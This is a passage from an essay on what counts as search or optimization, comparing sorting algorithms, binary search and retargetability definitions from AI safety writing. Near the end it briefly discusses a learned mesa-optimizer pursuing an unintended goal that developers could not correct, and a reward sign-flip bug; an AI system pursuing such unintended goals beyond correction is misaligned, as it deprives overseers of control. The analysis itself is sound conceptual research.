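Biologists who study how animals look for food, mates and nests have also tried to define search. In *Searching for Fundamentals and Commonalities of Search*, a chapter in a 2012 book on search in nature and in the mind, Hutchinson, Stephens and colleagues report that a group of these biologists could not agree on a one-sentence definition and settled on a list of components instead. A search has a goal, there is uncertainty about where the goal is, and the searcher varies its position in a way that is adapted to finding the goal. There is often also a rule for when to stop. "Position" can mean a place, a time of day, or whatever a person is attending to.

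This list includes uncertainty but not the number of candidates. Walking straight to something in plain view is not a search. Leafing through a book to find a passage is a search, but looking it up in the index is not, because an index, like a lookup table in a program, is meant to save people from searching again. Most searches also take several steps, and the searcher uses what they learn at one step to guide the next. Hutchinson and colleagues state that "a single-step process of selection between options is not search".

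Binary search does well by these criteria. Its goal is the target, which could be at any position at the start. Each probe depends on the result of the last one, and the procedure stops when it finds the target or runs out of positions. The scan does less well. Earlier numbers affect which number it returns, but it visits the items in the same order whatever it finds, and it can't stop early because the last number might be the largest. Hutchinson and colleagues use the "secretary problem" as their model of a sequential search. Applicants of varying quality arrive one at a time in random order, and an employer decides after each whether to accept that applicant or see another. Unlike in the scan, what the employer has learned so far determines when the search ends.

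The biologists' criteria therefore favour binary search over the scan, whereas ranking by number of candidates puts the scan first. They also distinguish the scan from the networks that Gross and colleagues studied, which find the maximum by weighing all four numbers at once in a single attention step. That step is as much a search as the scan is if the number of candidates is what matters, but it isn't a search if search has to be sequential.

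One remark in the chapter, however, counts against calling binary search a search. Hutchinson and colleagues imagine a blind organism that follows a chemical trail by a fixed algorithm. If the algorithm always leads it to the target, they say, its behaviour is like walking straight towards something it can see. Binary search is also a fixed algorithm, and it always finds a target that is in the list.

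A searcher may be uncertain where the target is, or uncertain whether its method will find the target. Binary search starts with uncertainty about the location, but its method is certain to work. If a search required uncertainty about the method, the scan and merge sort would be excluded too, since both always succeed. But so would an exhaustive search for the shortest route between two cities, which is guaranteed to find the answer if it has enough time. And whether an animal is searching would depend on its success rate. The chapter accepts something like this for certain ants that return to their nests by keeping track of their outward path. They seem to walk straight home, but their method is only approximate, and they routinely have to search for the entrance.

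The chapter is consistent about thermostats, saying they may lack the uncertainty that search requires. It is less clear about calculation. It lists solving algebra puzzles as a kind of search, but someone who knows the method for solving linear equations has no more uncertainty than a thermostat does.

### Comparing plans inside a network

Researchers who look for search in trained networks have used a version of the candidate test. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined the network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, and found that in many tactical positions it looks ahead to later moves when it chooses the current one. The researchers did not call this search, because they had tested look-ahead only along a single line of play and reserved the word for comparing several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior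 of chess neural networks*, studied the same network and found evidence that it considers several possible sequences of moves. The network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varied greatly with the position on the board.

These researchers must be looking for more than a comparison of options, or a network that finds the largest of four numbers would have been an equally good discovery. The chess network receives only the current position and has to work out the lines of play itself, while the other network receives its four options as input. If a search must construct its candidates as well as compare them, the ordinary scan of a stored list doesn't qualify. But a scan can meet this stronger condition with hardly any change to its code if it generates each item just before comparing it, for instance by computing 1,000 values of a formula and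 keeping the best.

A network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares, meets the stronger condition. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), it builds routes for a box by extending segments forward from the box and backward from the target until they meet. It may build several routes at once. As soon as one is complete, its stronger activations suppress the other routes, and the network deletes them.

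This usually produces the shortest route. To test whether the network compares routes by length, the researchers wrote two partly built routes into its starting state, one of length 13 and one of length 7. The network kept the longer route and deleted the shorter one. The researchers concluded that it favours whichever valid route is closest to completion, and that short routes normally win only because a route grows by one square per operation, so shorter ones are finished sooner. The network therefore does try out rival candidates, but it doesn't compare them by length.

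## Can the same list be sorted with and without search?

The Sokoban network usually finds the shortest route without comparing lengths, so a system's answers can be a poor guide to how it chooses them. Sorting shows this more clearly, because anyone can read the code. Computer scientists can define sorting without specifying a procedure. *What is a sorting function*, for example, defines it by properties that sorting algorithms share, regardless of how long they take. Many very different procedures fit such a definition. Hubinger and colleagues classify a system by the algorithm it runs, so each procedure must be judged separately, and some clearly search.

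### Shuffling until the list is in order

The clearest example of sorting by search is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. Given 7, 2, 9, 4, it might produce 4, 9, 2, 7, find that 9 is larger than the 2 after it, and shuffle again. Each shuffle has a 1 in 24 chance of being right, so bogosort needs 24 shuffles on average. Checking them takes an average of 40 comparisons, since most checks fail at the first or second pair. The number of shuffles has no upper limit, and in 36% of runs the list is still unsorted after 24. Shuffling n items takes about n steps, so the average running time grows in proportion to n × n!. Ten items need about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while merge sort needs at most 25 comparisons.

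Bogosort also fits the 2019 definition better than merge sort does, because it both generates whole orders and applies its test to whole orders.

The researcher who proposed counting candidates remarked that bogosort is probably the shortest sorting procedure to describe, because the programmer only has to state what a sorted list is, not how to produce one. The remark was part of the same argument that training is unlikely to produce networks that search. If computation is unlimited, the shortest program for a task is usually an explicit search with a simple objective, but a neural network has only a fixed amount of computation.

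Bogosort illustrates well how much computation search can take, but I doubt that it is much shorter than a program that sorts without search. A program with two nested loops can go through every pair of positions and swap the items that are in the wrong order. It is about as short as bogosort, and it sorts four numbers with six comparisons. So a preference for short programs doesn't favor search much when the task is sorting.

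### Scoring whole orders

Unlike bogosort, which makes no use of its failed attempts, an evolutionary algorithm scores each order and builds on the better ones. Scharnow, Tinnefeld and Wegener (2004), in *The Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms on Sorting and Shortest Paths Problems*, worked out how long a simple evolutionary algorithm takes to sort. The algorithm starts with a random order, makes one or more random moves, and keeps the result unless the score is worse. Each move either swaps two items or takes one out and reinserts it elsewhere.

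Suppose the score is the number of pairs in the right order. The list 7, 2, 9, 4 scores 3 out of 6. Swapping the 7 and the 2 gives 2, 7, 9, 4, which scores 4, so the algorithm keeps it. Swapping the 2 and the 9 would then give 9, 7, 2, 4, which scores 1, so the algorithm discards it. Moving the 4 into second place gives 2, 4, 7, 9, which scores 6.

Scharnow and colleagues compared five ways to score an order. All five give the best score only to the sorted list, but they differ greatly in how well they guide the algorithm. The growth rates in the table ignore constant factors.

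| Score | 7, 2, 9, 4 | 2, 4, 7, 9 | Average number of candidates for n items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 3 | 6 | between n² and n² log n |
| Items in the right place | 0 | 4 | between n² and n² log n |
| Length of the longest rising subsequence | 2 | 4 | n² log n |
| Fewest swaps that would sort the list | 3 | 0 | between n² and n² log n |
| Number of unbroken rising runs | 3 | 1 | exponential, under an assumption |

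The n² lower bound comes from the last move. At most two of the possible swaps, or two of the possible reinsertions, turn a given unsorted list into the sorted one, and the algorithm has to find one of them by chance. For 1,000 items, finding that move takes about 500,000 candidates on average. If the score counts pairs, the upper bound is about 25 million candidates. Merge sort needs at most 8,977 comparisons, and scoring a single candidate can take many comparisons.

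The number of runs is a poor guide because most useful moves don't change it. Suppose a list has one long run and one short run. Moving an item from the short run to its proper place in the long run leaves two runs, but so does the reverse move, so the algorithm accepts both. When the long run holds five-eighths of the items, moves between the runs shorten it at least five-thirds as often as they lengthen it, so the list tends to become less sorted. The proof of exponential time covers an algorithm that only reinserts items, and it assumes that a long run never merges with another run in a single step.

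These algorithms are searches by almost any standard, but they can gradually be made more direct. Happ (2009) represented orders as trees and showed that an evolutionary algorithm based on this representation sorts faster. Scharnow and colleagues used general-purpose moves because highly specialized ones would be "close to solving the problem directly".

Bubble sort specializes the moves by swapping two neighbours only if they are in the wrong order. Each swap adds exactly one to the score, which is the number of pairs in the correct order. Comparing the two neighbours is therefore enough to tell whether a swap will raise the score, and the procedure never has to calculate the score or undo a move. On 7, 2, 9, 4, it produces 2, 7, 9, 4, then 2, 7, 4, 9, and finally 2, 4, 7, 9, with scores of 4, 5 and 6. An evolutionary algorithm could follow the same path, but it would also propose and reject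 many other orders along the way.

### Making the same comparisons every time

Merge sort at least uses the result of one comparison to determine which items to compare next. A sorting network compares a fixed list of pairs of positions, whatever the items are, and swaps the two items in a pair if the first is larger. For four items, the pairs (1,2), (3,4), (1,3), (2,4) and (2,3) are enough. On 7, 2, 9, 4, the first two comparisons produce 2, 7, 4, 9. The next two change nothing, and the last swaps the 7 and the 4 to give 2, 4, 7, 9.

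The network compares these five pairs of positions whatever the input, even if the list is already sorted. Earlier swaps affect only which numbers are in those positions. We can therefore write the result as a formula. For inputs a, b, c and d, the smallest output is min(a, b, c, d) and the largest is max(a, b, c, d). The two in between are max(min(a, b), min(c, d)) and min(max(a, b), max(c, d)), with the smaller first. For 7, 2, 9, 4, these are 4 and 7. Evaluating this formula looks no more like search than addition does.

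Bogosort and the network both sort four numbers, but almost everyone would call bogosort a search and almost nobody would call the network one. They return the same list every time, so no test that looks only at behaviour can tell them apart.

### A sum that only the sorted order maximizes

The network sorts without search, even though sorting is an optimization problem in the strict mathematical sense. The quantity to maximize is the sum of each number multiplied by its position. For 7, 2, 9, 4, this sum is 7 + 4 + 27 + 16 = 54, and for 2, 4, 7, 9 it is 67, the highest of any order. If a larger number x comes before a smaller number y, swapping them raises the sum by (x − y) times the distance between their positions. Only the sorted order has no such pair, so every other order can be improved.

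A program can maximize this sum by trying different orders. Morales-Luna (2009), in *A straightforward local-search optimization algorithm on the symmetric group*, describes a method for problems of this kind. The program evaluates every order one swap away from the current one and moves to the best of them. He estimates that this takes on the order of n³ evaluations if the program considers only swaps of neighbours, and about twice as many if it considers all swaps. Merge sort and the sorting network reach the same maximum without computing the sum.

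The sum can also be maximized without trying any other order of the list. *Dynamical Systems That Sort Lists, Diagonalize Matrices and Solve Linear Programming Problems* (Brockett, 1988) studies the equation H′ = [H, [H, N]]. Here H and N are symmetric matrices (square tables of numbers mirrored across the diagonal), H′ is the rate at which H changes, and [A, B] means AB − BA. To sort a list, we put its numbers on the diagonal of H and the positions 1, 2, 3, … on the diagonal of N.

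Two numbers are enough to see how it works. Let H have a and c on its diagonal and b in the other two places. The equation then reduces to three rules:

- a′ = −2b²
- c′ = 2b²
- b′ = (a − c)b

Initially, a is near 7, c is near 2 and b is 0.1. While a is larger than c, b grows, and the larger b is, the faster a falls and c rises. Halfway through, a and c are both 4.5 and b is 2.5. After that, a is smaller than c, so b shrinks, and a and c change more and more slowly as they approach 2 and 7. The sum of position times value, a + 2c, goes from about 11 to about 16. It never falls, because its rate of change is 2b².

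The flow needs the small nudge at the start because if b is exactly 0, nothing moves, and 7, 2 stays as it is. With four numbers, all 24 orders are resting points like this, but only the sorted order is stable. Near any other order, a small off-diagonal entry that links two numbers in the wrong order grows, and the flow moves away.

Brockett showed that the equation is equivalent to a gradient flow, which always moves in the direction of steepest ascent. He was interested in using it as an analog computer, which calculates through continuous physical change. Bellette (2018), in *Dynamical Systems Doing Weird Shit*, explains that the answer is the flow's state after infinite time, and is unsure whether the method is practical.

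The flow is a hard case for the view that search requires rival candidates. It is a continuous relative of gradient descent, which Hubinger and colleagues count as an optimizer when it trains a network. Yet the flow never proposes an order and rejects it. Halfway through, the diagonal is 4.5, 4.5, which isn't an order of the list. If following a slope is enough for search, the flow sorts by searching, even though it goes through fewer wrong orders than bubble sort does.

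### Moving the test into the generator

Fast sorts may themselves be a form of search. In *A Synthesis of Several Sorting Algorithms* (1978), Darlington started with a definition of sorting that would be impractical as a program: generate every permutation of the list, then keep the one that is in order. From this he derived six well-known sorting algorithms, including merge sort, using a technique he called "filter promotion". The program applies the test as early as possible, rather than to finished candidates, so that it stops generating candidates that would fail.

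His derivation of merge sort begins with a permutation generator. The generator splits the list in two, produces every order of each half, and interleaves each pair of these orders in every way that preserves the order within each half. For 7, 2, 9, 4, each half has two orders, which makes four pairs. Each pair can be interleaved in six ways, so the generator produces all 24 orders.

The test then moves into the generator in two stages. First, the program discards any half that is out of order before interleaving, because interleaving never changes the order within a half. This removes 7, 2 and 9, 4 and leaves only 2, 7 and 4, 9. The second stage applies the test during interleaving. The generator builds each list one number at a time, and at each step it tries both the front number of the first half and the front number of the second. Only the smaller of the two can come next in a sorted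 list, so the final program, which is merge sort, takes the first if it is smaller and otherwise the second, instead of trying both.

Selection sort and bubble sort can be derived in the same way. One way to generate permutations is to put each item first in turn and permute the rest. When the test for sorted order is moved into this generator, only the smallest item can go first, which gives selection sort. Another generator passes repeatedly along the list and either swaps each pair of neighbours or leaves it alone, so that it eventually reaches every permutation. If it makes only the swaps that move towards sorted order, it becomes bubble sort.

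Newell and Simon (1976) had described the same thing in problem-solving generally. They wrote that when a program solves an equation by rearranging it, the generator "incorporates some of the tests the solution must satisfy", so expressions that would fail those tests never appear. They concluded that the amount of search doesn't measure intelligence, and that chess grandmasters need so few branches because they do more of the selecting before generating them. On this view, merge sort is a search so selective that it never generates a wrong candidate.

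However, deriving merge sort from generate-and-test doesn't show that merge sort is a kind of generate-and-test, because it can also be derived in other ways. *Another iteration on "A synthesis of several sorting algorithms"* (Howard, 1994) reports that Darlington and a colleague rederived four of the sorts in 1980 without generate-and-test. Howard derives the same four from the structure of lists. A list is either one item followed by a shorter list or two lists joined together, and a procedure can do its main work before or after it handles the parts. The four combinations give selection sort, insertion sort, quicksort and merge sort. *Deriving Sorting Algorithms* (2008) derives three faster sorts from insertion sort, and the derivation uses no test for whether a list is sorted. So how an algorithm was derived can't settle whether it searches, since merge sort can be derived both with and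 without generate-and-test.

Too many algorithms can also be derived from generate-and-test for that origin to distinguish search from other computation. Smith and Lowry (1990), in *Algorithm Theories and Design Tactics*, call it the most general paradigm for algorithms because it needs only a statement of the problem. For instance, a program could add 3 and 4 by generating whole numbers until it found one that leaves 3 after subtracting 4. If being derivable from generate-and-test made an algorithm a search, school addition would be a search with its test built into the generator, and so would nearly every other calculation with a checkable answer.

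### Splitting sets of candidates

Smith and Lowry describe a narrower category, "global search". Their examples include binary search as well as backtracking and branch-and-bound, two standard methods for hard combinatorial problems. A global search starts with a set of candidates that contains every solution, splits it into smaller sets, and uses filters to discard those that can't contain a solution. It rarely lists a set's members and instead uses a short description, which in binary search is the two ends of the remaining stretch of list.

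This classification is based on the steps binary search takes, not on the word "search" in its name. Similarly, the operations research paper *Branch-and-Bound Methods* treats Fibonacci search as an example of branch-and-bound. Fibonacci search narrows down the location of the lowest point of a function with a single valley.

Binary search is distinguished by the quality of its filter. Smith and Lowry's main example is a puzzle about sets of whole numbers. In one version, the goal is to find three numbers from 0 to 6 such that adding any amount from 1 to 6 to all three, wrapping around after 6, gives a set that shares exactly one number with the original. The set {0, 1, 3} works. For example, adding 4 to each number gives {4, 5, 0}, which shares only the 0.

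Their program decides number by number whether to include each one, using two filters. One checks that the set can still reach the right size, and the other checks that no overlap is already too large or bound to be too small. If the program has included 0 and 1 and ruled out 2, 3 and 5, only {0, 1, 4} and {0, 1, 6} are left. Neither works, but the branch passes both filters, so the program has to explore it. Smith and Lowry note that a perfect filter usually takes too much computation. In binary search, a single comparison is a perfect filter, because the half it keeps always contains the target if the target is in the list.

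Their scheme puts merge sort in a different class, divide-and-conquer. A global search splits a problem into parts and needs a solution to at least one of them, whereas divide-and-conquer needs solutions to all of them. Binary search can ignore half the list because the target is in the other half, but merge sort must sort both halves before it can merge them. This is a principled reason to treat the two differently without counting candidates.

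It works less well for sorting as a whole. Smith and Lowry have a third class, local search, in which a program moves from one candidate to a neighbouring one until it finds a solution. Bubble sort seems to belong there, since it reorders the list by repeatedly swapping adjacent items. But Howard points out that another computer scientist had classified bubble sort as a version of selection sort, which Howard counts as divide-and-conquer, because each pass moves the largest or smallest remaining item to its end of the list. Bubble sort can therefore be classed as local search or divide-and-conquer, depending on whether we look at changes to the whole list or at the placement of one item at a time.

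### Did the designer do the searching?

The opposing view is that a program with nothing left to test is not searching. Whoever invented merge sort had to find the method, which may have taken much trial and error, but the program only carries it out. *Search*, a set of notes on the subject, quotes Herbert Simon's remark that when someone solves a problem without backtracking, we tend to deny that they had to think and say that they "knew the answer".

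Simon's paper with Newell also supports this view. They say that we have a problem when we know how to test a solution but our generator doesn't immediately produce one that passes. By that standard, someone sorting 7, 2, 9, 4 with merge sort has no problem to solve. Someone looking for the shortest route through four cities also has 24 orders to choose from, but no known generator goes straight to the best order for every number of cities.

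Darlington's derivations also leave a lot to the designer. Each begins with what he calls an "inspiration step", a fact about the problem that the rules of transformation don't supply. He thought it impracticable at the time for a machine to carry out the derivations. Howard mentions that two other researchers later corrected two errors in the quicksort derivation. The designer had to work hard to find a good place for the test, but merge sort does none of that work at run time.

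Smith and Lowry's system for designing algorithms finds filters by searching exhaustively, to a fixed depth, through the conditions that any solution must meet. For the number-set puzzle this took about ten minutes, and the user then chose which filters to keep. Stronger filters take more computation to find, but they can greatly reduce the computation needed when the finished program runs. Search at design time can replace some of the search at run time, as it does in the puzzle, or all of it.

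Sorting networks can likewise be tested in advance instead of during use. By the zero-one principle, a network that correctly sorts every list of 0s and 1s will sort every list of numbers. The designer of a four-item network can test it once on all 16 such lists, and if it passes, its output never needs to be checked.

I find this persuasive as an account of where the trial and error went, but less persuasive as a claim that the designer chose the answer, since the program still has to make comparisons at run time to single out one order. It also doesn't fully cover binary search or argmax. Binary search for 16 begins by probing a 12, and the argmax scan of 3, 9, 4, 7 begins with 3 as its best number so far. The program has to reject both of these wrong answers, so some of the testing in these two procedures still happens at run time.

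## Does a fixed criterion rule them out?

The argmax scan and binary search reject wrong answers as they run, but a scan with "greater than" in its code can only look for the largest number. Another way to exclude such procedures might be to require that an optimizer be able to pursue a different objective, which a routine with one fixed criterion can't do. AI safety researchers call this ability retargetability, and sorting has it under some of their definitions but not others.

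### What it means to be retargetable

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* describes optimizing systems as ones that tend towards a small set of target states from many starting points, even if something disturbs them on the way. Such a system is retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different target and leave it an optimizing system. A robot that moves a vase to a certain spot is retargetable, because changing a few memory registers makes it move the vase somewhere else. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley generally isn't. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean changing the genetic code in all its cells at once.

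Flint uses retargetability to describe optimizing systems, not to decide what counts as one. The ball counts even though it has only one target. Even if it were used as a test, this version wouldn't exclude a sort with "less than" in its code. Computers store the characters "<" and ">" as 60 and 62, which differ in one binary digit, so changing that digit in the program's stored text makes it sort in descending order the next time it runs.

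*A new definition of optimizer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replaces the microscopic change with one that has a short description. Something is an optimizer if, for each of a very wide variety of other objectives, a short and concrete edit would turn it into a system that scores unusually highly on that objective. An edit is short if its description is significantly shorter than a description of such a system from scratch. The post criticizes Flint's definition as too broad because it covers an unattended toaster, which reliably turns bread into toast or charcoal. The new definition excludes the toaster because starting from a toaster hardly shortens the description of a machine that makes paperclips. It includes people because a change of motives is enough to turn a person into someone obsessed with paperclips. The edit must be concrete to rule out descriptions like "a toaster, but brilliant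 at making paperclips".

A third version, from *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022), is that a general-purpose search algorithm must take its target as an input rather than have it built into the process. For A*, a path-finding algorithm, the target is a location, which the algorithm uses to estimate the remaining distance. For Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs, it is a function that evaluates positions. The claim covers only general-purpose search, so it leaves open whether a procedure with a fixed target can be a more limited kind of search.

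In *What's General-Purpose Search*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) explains why a search might need to change targets. A path-finder looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, using the same algorithm with a different destination. Merge sort also calls itself on smaller problems, but each call gets a shorter list and the same criterion. The post contrasts retargetable search with "a hardcoded optimizer", which implies that a system with a fixed goal can still be an optimizer.

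This also matters in practice. Wentworth's earlier post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes that researchers find the search process inside a trained AI system and set its target themselves. That would work only if the target is separate from the rest of the process.

### Supplying the criterion from outside

The following Python function is an insertion sort, which takes each item in turn and puts it in its place in a growing list.

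```python
def sort_up(items):
    result = []
    for x in items:
        i = 0
        while i < len(result) and result[i] < x:
            i += 1
        result.insert(i, x)
    return result
```

Given 7, 2, 9, 4, it starts with the 7, puts the 2 in front of it, the 9 at the end, and the 4 between the 2 and the 7. The criterion is the second "<" in the fifth line. The function has no setting that would make it put larger numbers first. To let the caller choose, we need to change only two lines:

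```python
def sort_by(items, before):
    ...
        while i < len(result) and before(result[i], x):
```

The new input, `before`, is a comparator. If the caller passes "less than", `sort_by` makes the same comparisons as `sort_up`, in the same order. "Greater than" gives 9, 7, 4, 2, and "nearer to 5" gives 4, 7, 2, 9.

`sort_by` can produce any of the 24 orders of 2, 4, 7 and 9. To get 9, 2, 4, 7, the caller passes a comparator that ranks numbers by their position in that list. The same method works for any n distinct items, because each of their n! orders determines which of any two items comes first, and any correct sort will follow that rule.

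This flexibility is less than it seems, because a comparator that produces the order 9, 2, 4, 7 must already contain that order. A rule like "nearer to 5" doesn't contain the order it produces, and it works on other lists too. The comparator also has to be consistent. Four items form six pairs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to choose which item of each pair comes first, but only 24 of them correspond to an order. If a comparator puts 2 before 4, 4 before 7 and 7 before 2, `sort_by` still returns a list, but no order satisfies all three comparisons.

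The scan can also take a scoring function as an input. Given the list 3, 9, 4, 7, it selects 9 if each number's score is its own value, 4 if the score is closeness to 5, and 3 if the score is the number's negative. Any scoring function works, because numerical scores always give a consistent ordering. To select 7, we can score it 1 and the others 0.

Binary search accepts fewer criteria. The standard library of the Go programming language (2010) has a version that takes a yes-or-no test and returns the first position where the answer is yes. It requires the answers to switch at most once along the list, from no to yes. To find 16 in the list 2, 5, 8, 12, 16, 23, 38, the caller passes the test "is this item at least 16?" The answers are four noes followed by three yeses, so the function returns the fifth position. Seven positions allow 128 patterns of answers, but only eight meet the requirement,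 including all noes and all yeses.

| Procedure | Criterion the caller supplies | Criteria that work | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort of 4 numbers | which of two numbers comes first | 24 of 64 | 24 orders |
| Maximum of 4 numbers | a score for each number | all | 4 numbers |
| Binary search of 7 items | a yes-or-no test | 8 of 128 | 7 positions, or none |

Within that limit, the test can be about anything. The comments in the Go code include a game in which the player picks a whole number from 0 to 100 and the program finds it by asking questions such as whether it is at most 50. The criterion depends on a number that only the player knows. Git, a program that keeps successive versions of software, has a command that uses binary search to find the version that introduced a bug. The same command can find the version that fixed a bug or made the software faster, if the user tests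 for that instead.

### Interface and mechanism

The two sorts have the same mechanism (the steps that put the items in order) but different interfaces (what a caller can pass in). If search requires the target to be an input, `sort_by` qualifies and `sort_up` doesn't, even though both do the same thing when the comparator is "less than".

This makes it very easy to change whether a program qualifies. Go also has a function, `SearchInts`, which always uses the test "is this item at least x?" and lets the caller choose only x. Its body is a single line that passes this test to the general binary search, so if the general function searches, it would be odd to say that `SearchInts` doesn't. We could write `sort_up` as a one-line call to `sort_by` too. If a program always passes the same comparator, a compiler may copy it into the loop to save time. The compiled program then can't take a different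 comparator, but it still makes the same comparisons.

A caller can also make `sort_up` sort by a different criterion without changing the function. To sort 7, 2, 9, 4 in descending order, the caller negates them, sorts −7, −2, −9, −4 into −9, −7, −4, −2, and negates again to get 9, 7, 4, 2. Python's guide *Sorting Techniques* describes a more general method, in which the programmer attaches a value to each item, sorts by those values, and then removes them. This works even for complex numbers, which Python can't sort directly. Programmers seldom need the method now that Python's sort accepts a function that computes the value to sort each item by. To sort 7, 2, 9, 4 by closeness to 5 with attached values, we attach the distances 2, 3, 4, 1. The fixed "less than" orders the distances, so the result is 4, 7, 2, 9.

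The scan can serve any objective, even with "greater than" fixed in its code. If its options are the positions in the list rather than the numbers, then the numbers are the scores, and the list itself is the objective. A planner could score four plans by whatever objective it had and pass the scores to the same scan.

So an input test either counts sorting as search, because a caller can supply the comparator, or depends on how a programmer packaged the code. Packaging matters to someone using a routine, but the 2019 definition is about the algorithm a system runs.

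Retargetability also doesn't imply search. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) defines it for decision rules that take a parameter. In the paper's example, Pac-Man can die to a ghost or survive and reach one of two fruits. A rule is retargetable from death to survival if a single rearrangement of its parameter turns every case where it favours death into one where it favours survival. A rule that chooses the outcome with the highest utility meets this condition. If death has utility 10 and the fruits have 5 and 0, swapping the 10 and the 5 sends Pac-Man to a fruit.

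A rule that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1 is also retargetable. A rule that picks an outcome at random is trivially retargetable, because it never favours death over survival. Of Turner and Tadepalli's four rules, only the one that always chooses death is not retargetable. For lists, an equivalent retargetable function takes a position and returns the item there. It can return any item the caller wants, but it doesn't compare anything. Turner and Tadepalli want results that cover many kinds of decision-making, so a broad property suits their purpose, but it is too broad to identify search.

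### How short is the edit?

A better version of the criterion would depend on whether the system has a separable part that holds the goal, and how short an edit to that part would redirect the system, regardless of the interface. This version treats `sort_up` and `sort_by` alike, since each has one identifiable place for its sorting criterion. It also explains what is wrong with the function that returns the item at a given position, which is that it has no mechanism worth reusing.

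We can try this on a scan for the largest item:

```python
def largest(items):
    winner = items[0]
    for x in items[1:]:
        if x > winner:
            winner = x
    return winner
```

Changing ">" to "<" makes the scan return the smallest item. The program has 92 characters, not counting indentation, so specifying which one to replace takes about 6.5 bits, and the new character takes 7 more. Writing out the whole program at 7 bits per character takes 644 bits. Compression would reduce that figure, but the edit would still be far shorter, so by this measure the scan is very different from a toaster.

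For other objectives, the edit must include a new scoring function, but so must a program written from scratch. Starting from the scan therefore saves fewer than 92 characters, whatever the objective. That is most of the program's length if the objective is closeness to 5, but only about 1% if the scoring function is 9,000 characters long. *A new definition of optimizer* requires the edit to be "significantly" shorter but doesn't say whether this means a proportion or an absolute amount. If it means a proportion, the scan passes for simple objectives and fails for complicated ones. If it means an absolute amount, the scan fails for every objective, but only because it is a short program. Neither result has much to do with the scan's fixed criterion.

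The post also informally defines an optimizer as something that does well on some objective "for a reason that generalizes". The scan easily meets this definition. It works because its current winner beats or ties every item checked so far, which is true under any consistent ranking.

In binary search, a short edit can be harder to find than its length suggests. Changing "at least 16" to "at most 16" in the earlier example gives five yeses followed by two noes. Go's function then returns the first position, which holds the 2. According to the code's comments, "at most" is the right test for a list in descending order, so someone who reverses the comparison also has to reverse the list.

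*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a similar case, in which a bug reversed the sign of the reward used to train a language model. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language. As a result, the model learned to write fluent text with the most negative sentiment it could. A small edit had turned the training process into an equally capable one with the opposite goal, which is what Flint means by retargeting.

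The part that holds the goal may also not be where it appears to be. Flint gives a short Python program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. One line calculates an objective, (x² − 2)², and the next calculates its slope, but only the slope affects what the program does. Changing the subtracted 2 to a 3 in the objective line doesn't affect the answer, but the same change in the slope line makes the program find the square root of 3. Someone who tried to change the program's goal by editing the explicitly represented objective would therefore edit the wrong line.

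The right place to edit is harder to find in trained networks, but sometimes it can be found. The maximum-finding networks that Gross and colleagues studied give larger numbers more attention, so reversing the sign of the attention scores should make them attend most to the smallest number. On 3, 9, 4, 7, the 3 would get about 77% of the attention and the 4 most of the rest. This edit is much shorter than a new set of weights, so these networks pass the test about as well as the six-line program does. The vectors that Sen Sharma and colleagues copied between questions in Llama-70B are an even clearer example of a separable goal, at least when the question comes after the list.

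Developers can also build the separation in. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) describes a family of robot controllers that take the desired outcome as an input, often as an image, so developers don't need to train a separate controller for each objective. But even a system with a separate place for the goal may not handle every goal well. In *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026), researchers left trained prediction models and their planners unchanged and replaced the final goal with a nearby target from recorded experience. The planners then reached goals they otherwise missed, and more search aimed at the final goal didn't bring the same gains. The paper also proves that a planner that scores plans by their distance from the goal can get stuck even with perfect predictions. How retargetable a system is therefore depends partly on which targets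 we try.

### Searches with a fixed goal

If a fixed criterion disqualified a procedure, it would also exclude some of the clearest examples of search. Consider a game in which two players take turns to remove one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. This function works out whether the player about to move can force a win with n counters left:

```python
def wins(n):
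    return any(not wins(n - k) for k in (1, 2) if k <= n)
```

With five counters, the function first tries taking one. That leaves four, and it finds that the opponent can then win by taking one, so it rejects the move. It then tries taking two, which leaves three. Whether the opponent takes one or two of those, the first player can take the rest, so the function returns "true". This is a very small version of the tree search that chess programs use. It constructs possible lines of play, compares them and discards the bad ones.

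But the function has no input for a goal and no line that states one. The goal of taking the last counter follows from Python's convention that `any` returns `False` when it has nothing to check. With no counters left, the player about to move has no moves, so the function counts that player as the loser. To make it search for ways to avoid taking the last counter, we would have to add a rule that an empty pile is a win for the player about to move. That edit is short, so the function passes the edit-length test, but its goal is as fixed in the code as the "less than" in `sort_up`.

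Full-sized programs can be harder to redirect. A University of Vermont page on chess programs shows part of a hand-written evaluation function from Stockfish, one of the strongest engines. The function adds up terms for one side, such as its pieces, its pawns and how freely its pieces can move, and subtracts the same terms for the other side. One critic of retargeting points out that if we wanted Stockfish to maximize the number of pawns it ever has at once, its heuristics for judging who is winning would no longer speed up the search, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

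johnswentworth argues that heuristics often depend on the environment rather than the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, is a useful guide to most destinations on a road trip. But the critic expects efficient systems to rely heavily on heuristics that are specific to their goals. If so, making a search more efficient will often make it less retargetable, and the edit-length test will rate a specialized chess program below a six-line scan.

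Hubinger and colleagues don't seem to require a goal that can be changed from outside. A footnote in *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives TreeQN as an example of a neural network that is an optimizer by design. TreeQN plans by searching a tree of predicted future states. It learns its estimates of reward and value during training and has no separate input for a goal. The same footnote also mentions Universal Planning Networks, which do plan towards a goal supplied as an input.

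Their worry about mesa-optimizers also applies to fixed goals. The agent that heads for red objects instead of doors would be no safer if its preference for red were too entangled with its planning for anyone to change. It would be harder to correct, because its developers couldn't use Wentworth's proposal to give it a different target.

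## Does working on only one kind of problem rule them out?

A sort that accepts a comparator can be given many different goals, but it can only put items in order. One could exclude it by requiring an optimizer to work on many kinds of problem, as well as to have a replaceable goal.

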